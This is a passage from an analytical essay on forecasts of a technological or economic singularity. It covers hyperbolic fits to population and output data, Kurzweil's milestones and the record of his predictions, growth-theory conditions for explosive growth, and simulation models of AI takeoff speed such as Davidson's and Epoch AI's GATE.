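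Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, extended the method to output and share prices, also in *Physica A*. They used United Nations population figures from year 0 to 1998, world output over the same period as estimated by the economist Bradford DeLong, and stock indices including the Dow Jones back to 1790. Their basic equation has population growing as a power of itself greater than 1, so that it follows

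p(t) = A + B·(t_c − t)^z

with z negative and t_c as the date of the singularity. For output and share prices they applied the same form to the logarithm. If the logarithm itself goes to infinity, the quantity explodes far more violently than von Foerster's population does.

Johansen and Sornette's headline date is 2052, give or take ten years. They concede that direct fits are "highly degenerate", meaning that many different dates fit almost equally well. When they fitted the population data alone and left the singularity date free, they got 2078. They then added a wave whose swings get shorter as the singularity approaches, which cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size. But the wave adds three adjustable numbers to a model fitted to few data points, so a closer fit was to be expected. The fit with the wave had two solutions, 2056 and 2079, and they preferred 2056 because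 it fitted better.

To test the result, they dropped a few points from either end of the series. Seven of the eight versions agreed, and the range of ten years either way comes from those seven. The eighth, which stopped at 1970, gave significantly different results, so a forecaster fitting the equation in 1970 would not have obtained their date. This is a reason to doubt the curve's forecast for eighty years ahead.

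Johansen and Sornette also extrapolated the stock market. They forecast that the Dow Jones would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, but advised readers to take this with a "hand-full of salt". The index first closed above 40,000 in May 2024, about four years late.

They had received DeLong's figures from the economist Robin Hanson, who drew a different shape from them. His *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) is a working paper from George Mason University. In place of one accelerating curve he fitted several exponentials, in the simplest version a plain sum:

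Y(t) = a₁·e^(g₁t) + a₂·e^(g₂t) + a₃·e^(g₃t) + …

Y is world output, and each term represents a way of life, or growth mode, with its own constant growth rate g. The slow modes account for most output at first, until a faster one grows large enough to overtake them. In his preferred version, output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. The estimated doubling time for industry was 6.3 years, a pace the world economy had not yet reached because, according to the fit, the change from farming to industry was still incomplete.

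Hanson bases his forecast on a comparison of the modes, and nothing in his equation becomes infinite. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Another speedup of that size would make output double every nine to sixteen days. Each earlier mode had also multiplied output a few hundredfold before the next one began, and industry had already done about as much, so Hanson thought a new mode might appear within the next century. He called the evidence weak, and it is, because the pattern rests on only two transitions.

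The most careful of these exercises is David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), which Open Philanthropy issued with a technical working paper, outside any journal. Von Foerster's curve is exact, and every departure from it counts as an error in the data. Roodman built the departures into the process itself. In simplified form his equation is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + random shocks

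where Y is world output, dt is a short interval of time, and s, B and δ are constants. A lucky century raises output and so speeds up all later growth, while a plague does the reverse. The result is a spread of possible dates. From output data running from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, which makes each doubling of output raise the growth rate by nearly half. The median date of the explosion is 2047.

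Roodman also compared the history with what the fitted equation would have predicted at each point. Growth was faster than predicted during the Industrial Revolution and has been slower in recent decades. Without shocks, an exponent of 1.55 and present growth of 3 per cent a year place the singularity about 60 years away. Reaching it by 2047, the median date, would have required growth of around 6.5 per cent in 2019. The median date in effect assumes that the world economy is about to return to the fitted curve. He reads the infinity as a sign of long-run instability, not as a literal forecast, and allows that the economy could collapse instead.

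### How much the old data can support

There were no counts of the world's population in AD 1 or 10,000 BC. Historians have reasonable figures for a few empires and guess the rest, often by assuming smooth growth between dates they know something about. Johansen and Sornette acknowledge that world population figures for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical regression. The output data are weaker still. DeLong had no income records for most of history, so he inferred ancient output per head largely from how fast population was growing, on the assumption that better-fed people had more surviving children, which is half of Kremer's model. A hyperbola fitted to DeLong's output series is therefore partly a second fit to population, so the agreement between the two is less remarkable than Johansen and Sornette thought.

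New estimates of the ancient population can move the date when a fitted curve reaches infinity by centuries. Von Foerster and his co-authors claimed that Elizabeth I could have used the evidence of her time to predict this date, which they called doomsday, to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. But the curve that fits Yakovenko's data from 10,000 BC to 1700 reaches infinity in 3130. The pace of growth quadrupled around 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and only the data from then on give a date of 2030. A forecaster in 1700 who extended the earlier curve would have missed the later curve's date by 1,100 years.

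In the online essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, mainly argues that the estimates before about 1500 are too poor to show whether growth was accelerating steadily. A few separate spurts, chiefly the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution, explain the record about as well as a single hyperbola does. The hyperbola is simpler, because von Foerster's has only three fitted numbers, while Hanson's account needs two for each exponential. But simplicity is a poor reason to prefer it when the data are unreliable, and historians know of particular causes of the Industrial Revolution that a smooth curve leaves out.

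Forecasts for AI depend heavily on whether past growth accelerated continuously or in separate spurts. If growth has always accelerated because output feeds back into ideas, we should expect another acceleration, and the last fifty years are an anomaly. If it came in separate spurts, growth may stay steady until something new starts another, and the dates of earlier spurts give almost no information about when that will happen. Johansen and Sornette reached the first position and Hanson the second, using the same set of output estimates.

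The demographic transition is a problem for any version of the single curve. In Kremer's account, more people produce more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. Rich countries now have more output per person than ever but too few births to replace their populations, so the last step no longer holds. There is no obvious reason to expect a curve fitted to the period when it did hold to describe the period since.

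Scott Alexander (2019) gives the standard reply in *1960*. He accepts that slower population growth cancelled the singularity implied by von Foerster's equation, but argues that AI could turn money into researchers. Higher output would then buy more ideas without the population having to grow first. Anyone who finds the old feedback loop between population, ideas and output convincing has some reason to expect acceleration to resume if machines can replace people in research.

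The reply is plausible, but it undermines the predicted dates. The years 2026, 2047 and 2052 all come from extending the feedback loop as if it had never broken, and old data cannot be used to predict when a broken loop will restart. Population history can probably do no more here than make a feedback between ideas and output more believable.

### Kurzweil's milestones and his record

Ray Kurzweil dates the technological singularity to 2045, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and again in its 2024 sequel. His law of accelerating returns holds that technology speeds up its own development, because each generation of tools helps to build the next. In an appendix he gives this a simple form. Knowledge W grows in proportion to itself and to the resources that society devotes to it, and those resources also grow exponentially:

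dW/dt = c·e^(gt)·W

The constant c sets the strength of the effect, and g sets the growth of resources. The solution is a double exponential, an exponential whose growth rate rises exponentially. Like the solution of Ord's x·log(x) equation, it never becomes infinite.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 is when computing power passes a threshold he chose, not a point at which his equation breaks down. He projected that a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s. He put a human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second and humanity at ten billion brains, which also gives 10²⁶. With a trillion dollars a year spent on computing, each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all living people, and he judged that change profound enough to call a singularity. If he had chosen a millionfold advantage, the date would be about ten years earlier, with computing power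 per dollar doubling about once a year. The calculation also equates raw computing power with intelligence, which Thorstad's transistor figures give reason to doubt.

Kurzweil's better-known graph covers a much longer history. It plots milestones from fifteen lists of important events, which begin with the origin of the Milky Way or of life and end with modern inventions such as the computer. One axis shows how long ago each event happened and the other shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall near a straight line, which looks like billions of years of steady acceleration.

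Much of that line comes from how people choose milestones. If someone lists one event from ten billion years ago, one from a billion, one from a hundred million and so on, down to ten years ago, each gap is nine-tenths of the time since the earlier event. The points then lie on a perfectly straight line whatever the events are, and the line converges on the year the list was made. A scholar in 1500 who remembered the recent past in more detail than the distant past, as everyone does, would have produced much the same graph. Using fifteen lists does not remove this bias if everyone who compiled them shares it. Kurzweil's lists were not independent anyway, since he relied on a collection assembled by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis.

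Ray Kurzweil's predictions for specific years are easier to check. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described life in 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he divided the 2009 chapter into 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, a success rate of 86 per cent. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, divided the same material into 172 statements and asked volunteers to judge them. They rated fewer than half as true. Many of the predictions are vague enough that a sympathetic reader and a neutral one could reasonably disagree, but some were wrong, such as the claim that people would create most text by speaking to their computers.

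Armstrong organised a second round for 2019, in which the volunteers rated only about a quarter of 105 predictions as true or weakly true, and more than half as false. Kurzweil had written both chapters at the same time, so the drop suggests that his accuracy fell when he looked twenty years ahead instead of ten. He was looking forty years ahead when he fixed on 2045. Most people might still have got fewer of these specific claims right, since several described devices that did not exist in 1999. But the predictions mostly concern products and habits, so they are weak evidence about machines that surpass everyone.

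### Exponentials and S-curves

Modis read his milestones differently. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, he treated the gap between neighbouring milestones as a measure of how fast complexity was increasing. He fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that begins like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. The logistic fitted better, which implied that the rate of change had already peaked and would now fall. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), published in the same journal, he argued that natural growth never stays exponential and that Kurzweil had mistaken the lower half of an S-curve for the whole.

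Modis is right that growth meets limits, but his own forecast is no better supported. It relies on milestones that people selected, with all the faults just described, and on estimating the ceiling from the data, which is seldom possible.

Suppose, for example, that some measure of performance starts at 1, grows at first by a factor of 1.65 a year, and can never exceed 1,000. An analyst has nine yearly readings, from year 0 to year 8, and fits an exponential to them the usual way, by drawing a straight line through their logarithms.

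| Year | True S-curve | Fitted exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 7.34 | 7.29 |
| 8 | 51.8 | 52.6 |
| 12 | 288 | 380 |
| 16 | 749 | 2,740 |
| 20 | 957 | 19,800 |

Over the first nine readings, the exponential fit has an R² of 0.99996, where R² is the share of the variation in the data that the fitted curve accounts for and 1 is a perfect score. But the exponential is the wrong curve, and twelve years after the last reading it is too high by a factor of twenty. R² does not reveal the error because it measures only closeness to the data, and the exponential and the correct curve almost coincide over the period the data cover. If a series rises fiftyfold, almost any curve that rises fiftyfold in roughly the same way will have a high R².

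The ceiling is equally hard to estimate. If it were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the reading in year 8 would be 54.3 instead of 51.8, a difference of 5 per cent that ordinary measurement error could hide. An analyst who fitted an S-curve to noisy versions of the nine readings might get almost any ceiling. To choose between the curves, the analyst needs to know what limits the process or have later data not used in the fit.

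Statistical tests can be more informative when a series is long. In *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*), Béla Nagy and co-authors tested six series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. In all six, they could reject a constant exponential growth rate but could not reject faster-than-exponential growth, in which doubling times shrink.

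This result is the best support for Kurzweil's position from technology data. It uses measured performance instead of hand-picked milestones, and it tests the exponential against an alternative, whereas Kurzweil mostly relied on the look of a graph. But failing to reject a hypothesis is weaker than confirming it. The series also join quite different machines, from mechanical calculators to microchips, and a test for a single constant rate will reject a slow exponential followed by a faster one just as it will reject a smooth acceleration. The same ambiguity exists between Hanson's modes and von Foerster's hyperbola, though the data here are better. Nagy and his co-authors did not derive a singularity date from their result, but took it as a reason to ask whether such trends could be sustained.

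## What economic growth theory says about the conditions for a singularity

A curve fitted to past data can show that growth sped up, but not why it did or whether it will again. Growth theorists start with an equation for how research produces ideas and work out what conditions make growth accelerate.

### The production of ideas

Most economic models of an intelligence explosion, including Chan and colleagues', build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

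dA/dt = L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas, which economists usually measure by productivity, and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers produce only 68 per cent more ideas in a year. The exponent 1−β describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. In an earlier model by Paul Romer, β is 0, so a constant number of researchers produces exponential growth. Jones argued that β is above 0, which makes each further percentage gain harder.

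Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ/A^β. With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as A rises. If β is 0.5, every doubling of A cuts it by 29 per cent, as in the first section's p = 1/2 case. To hold growth at a steady rate g, the number of researchers has to grow at a rate of βg/λ a year. Jones thought this had happened in the United States, where the number of scientists and engineers doing research rose about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, while productivity growth did not rise.

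Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested the idea industry by industry in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (*American Economic Review*, 2020). They divided the growth that research achieved by the number of researchers. The number of transistors per chip kept growing by about 35 per cent a year, but this required the eighteenfold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites against Bostrom, so growth per unit of effort had fallen by nearly 7 per cent a year since 1971. Across the American economy, it had fallen by a factor of about 41 since the 1930s.

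The semiconductor figures are less discouraging than they look, because research productivity fell quickly mainly as a result of chips improving quickly, and each doubling made the next only slightly harder. If λ is 1, β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth in A, which for chips is 7/35, or 0.2. Bloom and his co-authors put β at about 3 for the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress has still needed ever more research effort in industries from farming to semiconductors.

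In the case Chan and colleagues consider, AI supplies the researchers, so L rises in proportion to A and growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. A β of 0.2 would easily meet this condition, but a β of 3 would not. Jones took λ to be at most 1 because researchers working at the same time tend to duplicate one another's efforts. Chan and colleagues' average λ of 1.40 is above that limit, which is a reason to treat it with caution.

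Ord points out that the equation, used this way, describes a growing number of equally able researchers but no increase in their intelligence. He regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on improving its own intelligence. Modelling that process remains an open problem.

### Full automation and the task that resists it

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the same reasoning to the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). If machines do all the work of producing goods, output is A·K, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines. If society reinvests a fixed fraction s of output, the stock grows at the rate s·A, minus wear and tear. Steady technical progress raises A, so growth accelerates without limit, although output stays finite at every date. If machines also do all the research, the model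 can produce a finite-time singularity.

An explosion is possible even if people keep some of the work. In the version below, α is the weight of machines in producing goods and κ is their weight in research:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

dA/dt = K^κ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, which do more research. In the long run, one per cent more technology brings 1/(1−α) per cent more machines and therefore κ/(1−α) per cent more research. With a constant number of people, growth explodes if κ/(1−α) is larger than β. If α, the weight of machines in producing goods, is about a third and β is 3, κ would have to exceed 2, so doubling the machines used in research would have to more than quadruple its output. That is implausible, so on these figures growth would not explode while people still did an essential part of the work.

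In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek review this literature and find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines that build machines can multiply without new ideas. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone, since research would still face diminishing returns.

In both equations above, more machines can always make up for a shortage of people. Aghion and his co-authors doubt this is realistic. They argue that tasks that are essential but hard to improve may hold growth back, however much other tasks improve. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, one input is a poor replacement for another.

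Suppose that production consists of two equally important tasks. AI does one of them, and its output x keeps growing. People do the other, and their output stays at 1. A standard formula for total output is

Y = (½·x^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

which becomes the square root of x when σ is 1.

| Output of AI's task | Total output, σ = 0.5 | Total output, σ = 1 | Total output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
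| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

With σ at 0.5, a millionfold improvement in AI's task slightly less than doubles total output. A hundredfold improvement cuts AI's share of income from half to 1 per cent, because buyers pay more for what is scarce. With σ at 2, the same improvement raises AI's share to 91 per cent.

A bottleneck can end an acceleration long before output approaches its ceiling. In the thought experiment in the section on the intelligence explosion, a research process in which AI starts with nine-tenths of the work and σ is 0.5 could become at most ten times as fast. But growth accelerates only while λ times AI's share of the value of the work is larger than β. On Chan and colleagues' averages, that share must stay above 72 per cent, and it drops below this once the software is about 3.5 times as efficient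 as at the start. By then, research would be less than three times as fast as at the start. For the acceleration to continue, AI would have to take over more of the remaining tenth.

Benjamin Jones (2025) later applied a similar model to separate fields of research, from cancer drugs to software design. In each field, AI's effect depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are.

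### Nordhaus's tests

Theories of this kind make predictions about ordinary economic statistics. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* (William Nordhaus, 2017) checked several of these predictions against American data. The *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* published a later version (Nordhaus, 2021).

Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", such as computers and software, and doesn't include research. Growth accelerates only because firms replace labour with capital that keeps improving, which requires an elasticity of substitution above 1. In his example the elasticity is 1.25, labour is constant and capital improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth changes little for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also soar, even as labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Output is finite at every date, so the model has no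 finite-time singularity, but Nordhaus uses "singularity" for any growth above 20 per cent a year.

He ran six tests on the supply side of the economy, with data series that end between 2012 and 2015.

| What the model predicts | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | Close to 1, and too uncertain to place above or below it | Ambiguous |
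| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 per cent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital makes up more and more of all capital | Its share had risen, mainly through intellectual property | Positive |
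| Hidden progress in computing raises productivity growth in other industries | No broad rise | Negative |

The American economy thus passed two of the six tests, and Nordhaus calls both results weak. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. Extending the trend in capital's share since 2000 puts that point at about 2100, give or take 20 years, while the trend in information capital would take more than a century. He calls such projections "primitive". They also assume a constant rate of change, although the process should speed up if the model is right. The rise in capital's share may also have nothing to do with computers, since some economists attribute much of it to housing or faulty measurement.

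Nordhaus also tested whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on goods whose prices are falling fast. If they did, the industries making those goods would come to dominate the economy. Across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, the share spent on these goods fell slightly, which lowered overall growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Later figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics change these results only slightly. Labour's share of income in nonfarm business fell to about 54 per cent in 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947, so the result on capital's share is now somewhat more positive. Output per hour has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year since 2019, up from about 1.5 per cent over the previous business cycle but no faster than the post-war average.

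The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* treats four of the six predictions as rejected. That is fair if the model is meant to describe the economy of recent decades. The tests are less informative about an acceleration that hasn't begun, because the elasticity could rise once machines can do new kinds of work. They also wouldn't detect a feedback loop inside a few AI companies until its products had spread through the economy.

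### Feedback between sectors

Jones's equation has one research sector, while Nordhaus's model has none. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model many research sectors, where progress in each raises research productivity in the others. They collect these effects in a feedback matrix and show that growth becomes explosive if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is greater than 1.

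A simplified case with two fields, software and chips, shows what the eigenvalue measures. Each number below is the percentage by which the field on the left can advance before diminishing returns cancel the extra research. The values are illustrative.

| | After a 1% gain in software | After a 1% gain in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software can advance by | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Chips can advance by | 0.3% | 0.7% |

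Neither field could keep accelerating alone, since 0.8 and 0.7 are both below 1. Suppose, though, that software improves by 4 per cent and chips by 3 per cent. Software can then advance by 0.8 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.4 per cent, and chips by 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.3 per cent. Both gains are 1.1 times the previous ones, and the same happens in every later round. This factor is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue. If each field's effect on the other were half as large, the eigenvalue would be 0.93 and growth would slow. With a single field, the matrix has one entry, λ/β, the returns to research.

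Davidson and his co-authors add an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. An estimate that covers only software could therefore miss an explosion that needs several loops together. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. This timing assumes that the automation happens, and it depends on the trends in AI progress used to set the other values. As in the two-task example, the result holds despite bottlenecks only if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

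Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate*, which draws on related mathematical work by two of the same economists, gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself. The odds are about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for better chip designs and 80 per cent for building more chip factories. Software is the fastest loop, so the two with higher odds would take longer to have an effect.

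### The time each round takes

These equations all treat feedback as continuous, meaning that each improvement helps researchers immediately. In reality, developers have to train a better model before it can help build the next one. Ord's August 2026 paper focuses on this delay, which he calls the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some positive minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite gain, so a finite-time singularity is impossible, however strong the feedback.

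In the equation dx/dt = 0.1·x², from the first section, x becomes infinite at year ten when feedback is continuous. If improvements take effect only once a year, x gains 0.1·x² at each step and remains finite, but its growth is still hard to manage. It reaches only 6.1 by year ten, then about 58 in year 13, 400 in year 14 and 16,000 in year 15.

Ord proves that a singularity in such a stepwise process requires capabilities that grow without limit and generation times that add up to a finite total. The total is finite if each generation takes half as long as the last, but not if the generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If generations shorten quickly enough, adding the same amount of capability each time is sufficient, but even enormous gains are not enough if generations shorten too slowly. Falling doubling times, like those in Chan and colleagues' calculation, therefore don't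 by themselves show that a singularity is approaching, because they can fall towards zero when generations stay equally long but each brings a larger gain than the last.

Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero. Developers can revise the software tools around a model in seconds, but a better initial training method takes months to produce benefits, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortened the loop, settle into a much faster exponential, and eventually level off. This path could still include an intelligence explosion. He notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation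 times.

### Explosive growth and modest estimates

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the case for explosive economic growth, meaning growth of roughly 30 per cent a year, or about ten times today's rate. Their main argument is based on increasing returns. Doubling the workers and machines in an economy should roughly double its output, and if the extra workers also produce ideas that everyone can use, output more than doubles. Investment can't increase the human population, but it could buy more AI workers, as in Alexander's argument, so the gains would compound.

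Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible once AI can do most human work, but that high confidence is unwarranted. *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, discusses why academic economists show so little interest in explosive growth if it is so plausible. Charles Jones and Daron Acemoglu have given different reasons for expecting slower change.

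In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones takes seriously the possibility that machines will do every task more cheaply than people, but he expects "weak links" to slow the effects. For example, if an industry that makes up 2 per cent of the economy became infinitely productive, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between it and everything else were 0.5, total output would rise by only about 2 per cent. In a related paper, Jones and Christopher Tonetti fitted a model with weak links to the history of American automation. Growth in the model accelerates for 75 years, but output is only about 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. However, a model fitted to past automation will tend to forecast slow automation, so it would underestimate growth if AI automated the remaining tasks much faster than earlier machines automated theirs.

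Acemoglu's estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is lower still. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that firms could profitably hand to AI within ten years, about 4.6 per cent, by an average cost saving of about 14 per cent, to get a productivity gain of around 0.66 per cent over the decade. He took the savings from experiments with the AI tools of the early 2020s and left out any speed-up of research by AI. He also assumed that AI would not replace most workers within ten years, so his estimate is compatible with Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion about what would happen once it could.

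Growth theory gives conditions for an explosion but can't establish which assumption will hold. Any date depends on values that the modeller chooses, above all the year in which AI takes over the research. Near the threshold, small errors in those values change whether the model produces an explosion. In the first section's example, x reaches infinity after a century with an exponent of 1.1 but never does with 0.9, even though after ten years it is 2.9 in the first case and 2.6 in the second. Ord adds that even exact measurements over a limited period could not confirm or rule out a singularity, because the returns might change later.

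## How simulation models of takeoff speed are built

To turn the conditions in growth theory into a number of years, a modeller has to assign a value to every input and run the equations forward on a computer. Tom Davidson did this for takeoff speed in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. His two milestones are AI that could readily automate 20 per cent, and then 100 per cent, of cognitive tasks. "Readily" means that firms would profit from the change and could make it within a year if they gave it priority. Davidson first estimates how much AI has to improve to get from the first milestone to the second, then how fast it will improve.

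### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson uses effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithm quality, to measure the distance to AI that can do every cognitive task. He assumes that some very large amount of computing power would have been enough to train such AI with 2020 algorithms. Better algorithms only reduce the amount needed. His median estimate for 2020 algorithms is 10³⁶ arithmetic operations, about 300 billion times the largest training run when he wrote. He took the range of estimates from Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast based on brains and evolution.

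Davidson then guesses that AI able to do 20 per cent of tasks would need a ten-thousandth of this, or 10³² operations. The evidence on the size of this gap is mixed. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, and Davidson's impression from using both is that two more steps of that size might cross the gap, making it about a hundred-thousandfold. A comparison with human brains suggests a much smaller gap. A brain 10 per cent larger goes with about five extra IQ points, so one ten times larger would go with about 120, and an equivalent increase in AI might take only ten to a hundred times as much computing power to train. Davidson calls this extrapolation heroic, and he allows for a gap of anywhere from tenfold to a hundred-millionfold.

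Davidson's model defines speed as the growth of effective compute in the largest training run. Effective compute is the product of the money spent on computing for the run, the computing power each dollar buys, and the quality of the algorithms. Davidson expects all three to grow faster once investors "wake up" to what AI is worth. Worldwide spending on AI chips then doubles about every three years, and the share of those chips used in the largest run triples every year until it reaches a cap. Spending on hardware research grows by 17 per cent a year and on software research by 25 per cent. He estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative research spending produces five doublings of computing power per dollar, but only 1.25 doublings of algorithm quality.

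With these figures, the largest training run grows about fivefold a year at first, then about two and a half times a year once the share of chips reaches its cap. At these rates, crossing a ten-thousandfold gap takes around eight years. When Davidson adds delays and bottlenecks that this rough calculation leaves out, the estimate rises to about twelve years.

The model described so far doesn't include AI labour. Davidson adds it using the same kind of formula as the two-task example in the previous section, with the elasticity of substitution set at two-thirds. If AI automates a share x of tasks, people can move to the rest, which multiplies output by 1/(1−x). Adding more AI labour to the automated tasks can raise this multiplier further, but even an unlimited supply can't raise it above 1/(1−x)³. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating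 three-quarters by between 4 and 64. Davidson applies this formula to research as well as to the economy. He also limits research by inputs that extra AI workers can't replace, such as equipment in hardware research and computing power for experiments in software research.

At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute in the largest training run, then how many tasks AI can do with that much compute, then how far research and spending advance with AI's help. That help shortens takeoff from twelve years to about five. A simple calculation in one of Davidson's footnotes gives almost the same ratio. It assumes that progress speeds up in inverse proportion to the share of tasks still left to people. Automating the last four-fifths of tasks would then take 0.32 units of time instead of the 0.8 it would take at a constant speed, making it 2.5 times as fast.

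With Davidson's best guesses as inputs, the model gives a result of five years. To show the uncertainty, he ran it 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he had set (a Monte Carlo simulation). He rejected draws in which AI could already automate more than 1 per cent of the economy. This removed many of the widest gaps and is one reason the median is only about three years. The table also gives the probabilities he settled on after adjusting for what the model leaves out.

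| Chance that takeoff is shorter | Years, from the simulation | Years, in Davidson's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 |

His own forecast gives more probability than the simulation does to both very short and very long takeoffs. He added about ten percentage points to the chance that takeoff lasts less than a year, mainly because progress might come in jumps. Otherwise, he lengthened takeoff by about 30 per cent to allow for delays in using AI and gathering data.

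Davidson also moved one input at a time from its cautious value to its aggressive one. The training requirement mattered most, followed by the size of the gap, the loss of efficiency when many researchers work in parallel, and the returns to software research. When he reran the model with a median requirement of about 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶, the median takeoff time fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2033.

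The two most important inputs have the weakest evidence. Nobody has trained an AI that does every cognitive task, so the training requirement for full automation is based on an analogy with biology. The gap between that requirement and the one for moderately capable AI is based on impressions of two early language models and on IQ scores. Results that hold over a wide range of inputs are more useful. If AI is already worth trillions of dollars a year, a takeoff lasting decades is hard to reconcile with that value unless full automation is extremely difficult, because that much money would quickly pay for larger training runs. For a given training requirement, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner, since moderately capable AI arrives earlier and speeds up the research.

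### GATE and the optimising economy

Davidson describes his assumptions about investment as "hacky". In his model, spending follows its old trend until AI can automate a certain share of tasks (6 per cent in the main text, 3 per cent in a footnote), then switches to faster rates that he chose. The research organisation Epoch AI programmed the model and built *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* so that anyone could change its inputs. Epoch AI later made its own model without such a switch.

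In *GATE* (2025), an imaginary planner runs the world economy. The planner divides output between consumption, AI chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories, to maximize the value of a typical household's consumption over time. Automation works much as it does in Davidson's model. Once the effective compute used in training passes a threshold, each further tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks, until none are left. Automation raises output, and the planner can invest part of the gain in more AI. Adding chips faster costs disproportionately more, which keeps the economy from shifting to AI all at once.

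The planner's knowledge makes a large difference to the results. Davidson's investors respond after AI has proved useful, whereas the planner in the basic version of GATE knows in advance how much computing power full automation takes, and so invests long before the returns arrive. Epoch AI later reported that the optimal AI investment for 2025 in its simulations was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Under the default settings, the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, according to the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*.

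These figures could show either that the model is wrong or that the world invests far too little in AI. Epoch leans towards the second view, though it grants that the model misses core economic dynamics. It also worries that modellers who keep adding bottlenecks until the results look reasonable are choosing the answer themselves. That worry is fair, but the investment is so large mainly because the model's planner knows how much computing power will automate everything. Real investors can't be sure that a given amount will be enough, and many would lose their money if it wasn't.

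An optional part of GATE makes the planner uncertain about how far automation will go. For example, the planner might start with a 50 per cent belief that all tasks will be automated, 25 per cent that automation will stall at 40 per cent of tasks, and 25 per cent that it will stall at 70 per cent. When AI passes 40 per cent of tasks, the planner rules out the first stall and raises the probability of full automation to two-thirds. When AI passes 70 per cent, the planner becomes certain of full automation. This uncertainty delays investment, but the model still assumes that automation actually reaches 100 per cent. GATE can therefore show how investors' doubts would affect the path of AI, but it offers no evidence on whether those doubts are correct.

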